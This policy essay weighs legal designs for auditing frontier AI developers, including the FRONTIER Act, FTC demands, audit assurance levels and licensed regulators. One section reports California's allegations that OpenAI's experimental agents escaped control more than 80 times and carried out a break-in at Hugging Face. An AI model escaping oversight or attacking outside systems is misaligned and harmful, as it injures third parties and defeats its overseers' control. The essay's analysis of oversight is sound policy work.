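OpenAI has endorsed the audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A large developer may prefer one federal rule to several state ones, and it can afford the cost more easily than a smaller rival, so the endorsement doesn't prove that the requirement is weak. Amuse on X reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, thinks private audits are not enough on their own and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

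According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and possibly a full House vote in December, as part of a larger package. He called the process "frustratingly slow".

### Who gets to regulate

The FRONTIER Act would also take some power from the states. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that the act would stop states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal. A broader June draft by the same two sponsors would for three years override state laws on how companies build AI models, but leave in place general consumer protection law and state rules on how people use the models.

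Developers can reasonably complain about having to meet three or more sets of rules for the same model. A single federal audit could also be better than several state ones if it let auditors see more. But if Congress overrode the Illinois audits and the federal agency then enforced its own rules weakly, no state could fill the gap with a stricter law. The bill would reduce this risk somewhat by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law.

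In December 2025, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws without Congress by ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect as planned in January 2026.

Developers can also sue on their own behalf. That December, xAI sued in federal court over another California law, which requires companies to disclose what data they used to train their models. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Laws that require companies to share secrets with an official are probably easier to defend than laws that require publication, because an unpublished secret keeps most of its commercial value.

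### California sues OpenAI

Authorities can sometimes act against AI developers without an AI law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under two much older areas of law. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that the company's testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it harmed or endangered a considerable number of people.

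OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI itself says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

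These claims concern whether OpenAI's safety statements were true. The state is trying to compare those statements with the company's monitoring records after something went wrong, a comparison an auditor would have made beforehand.

Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in late September. In the investigation, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

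The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A company can answer a subpoena slowly or narrowly until a judge orders it to do more. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the evidence, because each side in a civil case can normally demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. Bonta also doesn't face the standing problem that defeated GAO in *Walker v. Cheney*.

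OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

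California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading messages a company sent. In 2020, a California judge counted about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic implants and ordered the company to pay $344 million, which an appeals court later reduced to $302 million. An order to change how it tests models could matter more to OpenAI than the money.

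The California Attorney General's office already had unusual power over OpenAI because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The office investigated OpenAI's 2025 restructuring for about a year and a half and secured concessions, including a commitment to prioritise safety, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The state would have less leverage over an ordinary company.

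### The FTC inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI developers in the summer of 2026. On 14 October, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. Citing a person familiar with the matter, Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the agency asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It also planned to make senior executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to say more about the inquiry.

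The FTC used civil investigative demands. *Explaining civil investigative demand* (Rijo, 2026) describes these as orders that can compel documents, written answers or testimony before any lawsuit begins. They cover much of what evaluators ask for but often don't get, including internal records and interviews with executives. The FTC can also demand marketing materials and compare what a company told customers with what it knew. If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

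The FTC can act against conduct that is unfair or deceptive to consumers. A false statement about a chatbot's safeguards easily fits that description, but an internal experiment that endangers strangers fits it less well. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can seek an order against the conduct, and penalties if the company breaks that order.

During an inquiry like this, neither the FTC's demands nor the companies' answers are normally public, and the agency can close a case without explaining in detail what it found. If it does so here, outsiders won't know whether the companies' safety claims were accurate or the FTC just couldn't prove that they had misled anyone.

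*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC is also investigating METR. Curi reports that the FTC planned to send demands to outside AI organisations later. METR's files could be valuable evidence, since its staff have seen internal records at several developers. But a developer may share less with an evaluator if the evaluator's notes could reach an enforcement agency. Legal powers can therefore make voluntary access harder to get, unless the law also protects the information evaluators hold or entitles them to see it.

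### Where legal powers fall short

An authority needs experts before it can use a right of access well. In 2025 the EU's AI Office had slightly more than 125 staff, many of whom worked on research funding and other policy rather than enforcement. It can appoint outside experts, but it would recruit them from the same small group as the evaluators and developers do. The FRONTIER Act would need a capable licensing office in Washington, and the LessWrong essay mainly criticises the bill for barely creating one. Without such an office, officials would license verifiers whose work they could not judge. Amuse on X worries instead that too few organisations will qualify as verifiers to assess the very large developers quickly enough for a growing industry to survive.

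Legal procedure is also slow compared with AI development. The Commission may have to request documents, find them inadequate, consult the member states' representatives, evaluate the model, hear the developer's defence and then defend its decision in the EU's courts. Each step protects companies from careless or unfair decisions. But if the process took two years, as the X case did, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. Powers to get information are therefore likely to be more useful than fines for urgent problems, as long as the developer doesn't contest the requests.

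Much of what officials learn will stay secret. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its emergency office will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Some of this secrecy keeps unfixed weaknesses from being exploited, but it also makes a regulator as hard to judge as an evaluator that publishes nothing. Even with heavy redactions, METR's assessment of Anthropic gave the public more information about how fast the company was progressing than any of these laws requires an authority to publish.

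Politicians can also change what an authority does without changing its powers. By law, the FTC has five members, no more than three from one party. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in 2025, and only two members voted on orders about personalised pricing on 28 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy on AI. He may have sound reasons for investigating the developers and METR. But the administration that decides how hard to press the companies also wants them to stay ahead of China, and a company might hope to settle an inquiry by pleasing the White House.

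State and European authorities also face political and economic pressures. Bonta is an elected politician who can gain from suing an unpopular company, but Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, which gives its politicians a reason to go easy on AI companies. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and wants European AI companies to grow. In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028. It left the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models in place, but the Commission still decides when to use them.

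## Designs that combine legal access with independent judgement

Authorities with legal powers over AI developers often lack experts, and most experts who evaluate models have no such powers. Several proposals would combine legal powers with expertise. They differ over who should examine developers and who should pay, but the usefulness of each depends on how much an examination can prove.

### How much an audit can prove

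Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels are the most detailed attempt to describe how to combine legal access with independent judgement. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on the developer's unverified claims.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it can catch | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with one system; several versions of the model, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Anything the company conceals; gaps between its documents and what staff do |
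| 2, moderate | Several months; partial access to models' internals, samples of training logs, records of past incidents, and staff from several departments | Carelessness; a company's selection of its most favourable test results | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring system |
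| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with tamper-evident records, hardware tests and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Anthropic expects to spend far more than that on Accenture's evaluators, so money is not the main obstacle for a large developer.

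A favourable report means different things at different audit levels. After a level 1 audit, the auditor might say that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After a level 2 audit, the auditor might say that it repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Neither statement rules out a more dangerous model elsewhere in the company.

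An abstraction error, as Brundage and colleagues call it, occurs when a true finding about one part of a company misleads people about the whole. A developer's public chatbot may have strong safeguards while a customer has a version with weaker ones. The developer's login system may be excellent while its model weights are easy to steal, and a thief could run the stolen model without any safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies, including their computing hardware and decision-making. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

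METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic resembled level 2 in length and in its use of interviews and internal data, but METR studied one question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole.

A developer could agree to a level 1 or 2 audit without a law requiring it. A voluntary level 3 audit is harder to imagine, because the auditor needs authority to examine anything for years, somebody other than the developer has to pay, and an oversight body has to see the unredacted reports. A developer might promise all this and then withdraw when the auditor came close to finding something embarrassing.

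Two of their other recommendations would discourage companies from refusing access. If a company denies access without a good reason, they want auditors to assume the worst, as financial auditing standards already allow. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US audit regulator, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards.

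### Who should examine developers

Governments could do the examining themselves, but in some risky industries they don't. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it in nine auditing systems, nearly all of them American.

Public bodies tended to do more of this work where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies. In aviation, the government is heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the government checks only the auditors.

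Stein and colleagues apply this pattern to AI, recommending that public bodies, or experts they appoint, take part directly in the deepest tests for critical dangers such as help with weapons. These tests need access to a model's internals, and their results could show criminals how to misuse it. Private auditors, overseen by a public body, could handle reviews of company governance, most security audits and simpler model tests.

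A public body with this role might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU, so the EU's AI Office would probably have to grow. Stein and colleagues, who made this staffing estimate, call it a rough first attempt. They based it partly on the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024, which they put at $25 billion. The industry has grown a great deal since.

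They also studied who audits each industry, not how well the audits work. The US aviation regulator, their example of heavy public involvement, approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees. The pattern is therefore a sensible guide to what governments have found necessary, but it doesn't prove that copying it would make AI safer.

### An industry-funded body

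In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He based the idea on FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds and which oversees brokers under SEC supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, no developer could release a model in the United States without going through it. Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. The accord that the developers signed in September did not create such a body.

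In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) support the general idea but think its success depends on details that Hassabis left open. Vinh Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, Elham Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Kat Duffy is a technology policy researcher. They worry that a body funded by the companies it tests would have the same conflict of interest as the credit rating agencies.

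Their solution is to divide the work and the money:

- Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining what counts as "safe" and "tested".
- The developers would pay for shared testing equipment and software, so that different evaluators' results are comparable.
- Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. One might have experience with classified research, for example, and another with civil rights.

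Developers would also have to promise money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally. They could no longer quietly withdraw one while providing the other. This is better than the common fund described earlier, which could choose an assessor but not secure its access. But until the law makes participation compulsory, a developer can still refuse to sign.

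Nguyen and colleagues also expect some findings to be national security secrets. They propose public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for officials with clearance. They want the government to define these categories before the first finding, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has set its limits. The public might still get too little information, since a rating alone would be hard to trust while experts disagree about how to measure the risk.

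### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes giving private organisations a bigger role. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark works at Anthropic, so he has an interest in how governments regulate AI.

They see two problems with current approaches. Governments struggle to turn broad aims into technical rules, and the industry bodies that write technical standards don't answer to voters. Leaving standards to engineers worked well for steam boilers because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. It works less well when people disagree about the aim, for example, about how much unfairness to accept in exchange for efficiency.

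In their system, the government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve those results. Every company in the industry would have to hire a licensed regulator, which could write rules, monitor the company and fine it. Companies could switch regulators, but regulators should compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency, because any that missed the government's targets would lose their licences. The verifiers in the proposed FRONTIER Act would also need licences, but they would judge a developer's own safety framework instead of writing rules for it.

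The system depends on the government being able to measure results. That is feasible for car accidents, which are common, but not for catastrophes. Suppose that companies under a good regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and companies under a poor one have a 5% chance. After three years, the good regulator would have a 97% chance of a clean record and the poor one an 86% chance, so the government could learn very little from a clean record. It would have to measure more frequent events instead, such as how often hired hackers manage to steal a model in a drill. Somebody in government would still need enough expertise to choose the right events.

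### One disagreement under four designs

The practical differences between these powers are easiest to see when an evaluator and a developer disagree in good faith.

In a hypothetical experiment, an evaluator gives 80 people with no laboratory training a harmless task that resembles part of making a biological weapon. Forty can use a developer's unreleased model, and 12 succeed. The other 40 can use only the internet, and 5 succeed. The evaluator concludes that the model has crossed the developer's danger threshold. The developer reasonably objects that the result could be luck. Even if the model were no help, a gap this large would appear in roughly 5 to 10% of such experiments, depending on the statistical test.

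| | Voluntary agreement | Fiscal-council design | Audit-regulator design | Regulator with power to stop release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the evidence | The evaluator, as far as its contract allows | The oversight body, which has a legal right to the records and the model | Inspectors, who can also question staff | The regulator and any experts it appoints |
| Who may publish | The evaluator, subject to any redactions or veto in the contract | The body, without the developer's approval, except for secrets that the law protects | The regulator, but it keeps some criticisms confidential while the developer has time to fix the fault | The regulator, which gives reasons for its decision and leaves out dangerous details |
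| What the developer must do | Keep its own promises, which it can revise | Comply or explain: add the safeguards or publish its reasons for not doing so | Fix the fault by a deadline | Hold the model back until the regulator or a court clears it |
| What happens if it refuses | Bad publicity, if the evaluator is free to speak | A court can order it to provide access or reasons, but it can still release the model | The regulator publishes the criticism and can impose a fine | Large fines, or a court order against release |

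Under the voluntary agreement, the two sides might settle the matter sensibly, as METR and Anthropic largely did in November. But a developer with a veto could keep the experiment secret.

The fiscal-council design suits an honest scientific dispute. Everyone could see the numbers and the developer's reply, and another team could repeat the experiment with more people. If 400 people took part and succeeded at the same rates, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. However, the developer could release the model before that team finished.

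An audit regulator would be more useful if both sides agreed that there was a fault, such as a filter that users could easily get around. The developer would then have a reason to fix it quickly and avoid publicity. In this case, they disagree about whether there is anything to fix. The deadline for fixes would also have to be much shorter than the 12 months American accounting firms get, and the law would have to specify whether the developer could release the model in the meantime.

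The power to stop a release matters most when other people would suffer the harm. Suppose that delaying a model would cost the developer $500 million, while releasing it now carries a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But if the developer could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss from releasing the model is only $200 million. It would do better to release the model, even if it fully accepted the evaluator's finding.

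A regulator can also be wrong and deprive people of a useful product. A law could limit this harm by allowing only a short delay at first, while a second team repeats the experiment, and by giving the developer a right to appeal. The law would also need to cover internal use, since a ban on release would not prevent an accident inside the company.

### Objections to legal powers

Critics worry that legislators will write today's poor measurements into law. A Chinese technical standard shows how this might happen. According to Hadfield and Clark, it requires developers of generative AI to prepare at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so it could comply while answering one in twenty of the dangerous questions. The rules are clear, but Hadfield and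 Clark say their effect on the quality of AI systems is unknown.

Legislators can avoid much of this problem by putting rights of access, publication and reply into the law and leaving the tests to experts who must revise them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single model's score on a given day. They also suggest acknowledging that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. This approach works less well for fines and bans, because a company needs to know in advance what it must not do. Harsher penalties also require more reliable measurements.

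Severe consequences can also distort the evidence. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the old version of Anthropic's safety policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. An independent body could instead judge whether a developer had reached a threshold, but the developer would then have a reason to hide evidence from it. The body would therefore need strong rights of access before it could impose strong penalties.

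*Political interference* is harder to prevent, as the fate of Hungary's first fiscal council shows. Fixed terms, multi-year budgets and a second institution's consent to appointments help, but a determined majority in the legislature can repeal them. Evaluators with private donors are a useful backup because the government doesn't control their budgets. The FTC's investigation of METR shows that they aren't completely safe either.

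A regulator may also come to serve the industry it oversees. FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry representatives, but Nguyen and colleagues report continuing concern that the public members' conflicts of interest can change the board's priorities. Cooling-off periods and separate funding should reduce this kind of capture, and evaluators assigned at random would have less reason to please a developer. The risk of capture is at least as strong an objection to voluntary oversight, because the developer chooses the evaluator.

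Staff may speak less openly if their words could lead to a fine. An engineer might tell a visiting METR researcher that a monitoring system often fails, but call a lawyer before telling a regulator. American aviation has partly addressed this problem since 1976 by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly keep evaluators' interview notes from prosecutors, while letting prosecutors obtain the same facts from company records. Some rule-breakers might escape punishment, but evaluators would probably hear about more faults in time to fix them.

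Developers might also move their headquarters to a country with weaker laws, but this would not help them much if stricter laws applied to everyone who sells in a large market, as the EU AI Act does. Hassabis's plan would eventually use access to the American market in the same way. Hadfield and Clark suggest that private regulators could hold licences in several countries, and that governments could recognise one another's tests, so a developer would not have to repeat every test.

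These measures would not reach a model that a company trains and uses only abroad. Market rules also have limited force against a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. Only an agreement between governments could cover such cases, and each government would want proof that the others were complying. Brundage and colleagues think verifying an agreement between the United States and China may eventually require level 4 audits, but nobody can carry out such an audit yet.

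### Voluntary practice first, law later

Some supporters of regulation think companies should try out safety practices before governments require them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind companies' current safety policies, argued for this in 2024 as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He now works on Anthropic's safety policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

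*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) discusses promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguards Y in place". If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model. Karnofsky gives an example of how such promises might become law. For one to two years, more companies would publish voluntary commitments and learn which tests and safeguards were practical. Formal standards and outside audits would follow. Governments could begin to require the commitments that had worked, perhaps as soon as about two years from the start.

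He did not think voluntary promises would be enough, because he expected companies to race towards large commercial opportunities despite them. He wrote that developers should ultimately face stricter rules than they would choose for themselves. He also accepted "escape clauses", which would let a company abandon a commitment if a less careful rival was about to overtake it.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Carnegie Endowment), Karnofsky (2024) argues that rigorous methods could take decades to mature, so companies should adopt imperfect ones now and keep improving them. He says a company can revise its policy whenever it learns something, but governments can't easily do the same because each change to a law means another political fight, and an agency is hard to abolish once it has powers.

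Later events partly support his view. California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which the leading companies had begun to do voluntarily, so legislators had examples of what a framework might contain. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explains that he hoped voluntary practices would become a "floor" for regulation if politicians were willing to act, and thought they might be the best available protection if politicians were not.

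But a company can lower that floor before it becomes law, as Anthropic did when it weakened its pause pledge in February 2026. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky advocated that revision. Karnofsky now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. He may be right that the old rules were badly designed, and he expected a trial period to reveal such flaws before the rules became law. However, Anthropic corrected the mistake by reducing its own obligations, so a legislator who copied current practice would now copy a weaker promise.

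His argument is much stronger for some parts of oversight than for others. Nobody knows exactly which test result should stop a release, so experiments are valuable for working that out. But no mature science of AI risk is needed for a right to see documents, a duty to disclose redactions or protection for employees who talk to evaluators. Public auditors and bank examiners have used similar rights for decades.

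Karnofsky's suggestions for early laws partly reflect this. One is to require outside audits but let companies decide the details. Another is to create government institutes that publish reports but cannot enforce them, and to give them more or less power later, depending on how credible they prove. Such an institute would closely resemble a fiscal council if the law also gave it access.

His sequence has no trigger for moving from voluntary practice to law, although he recommends clear triggers to companies. Legislators could write such a trigger into the law. For example, an oversight body could get rights of access and publication immediately, but could gain the power to delay a release only once independent teams can run the same test and get similar results.
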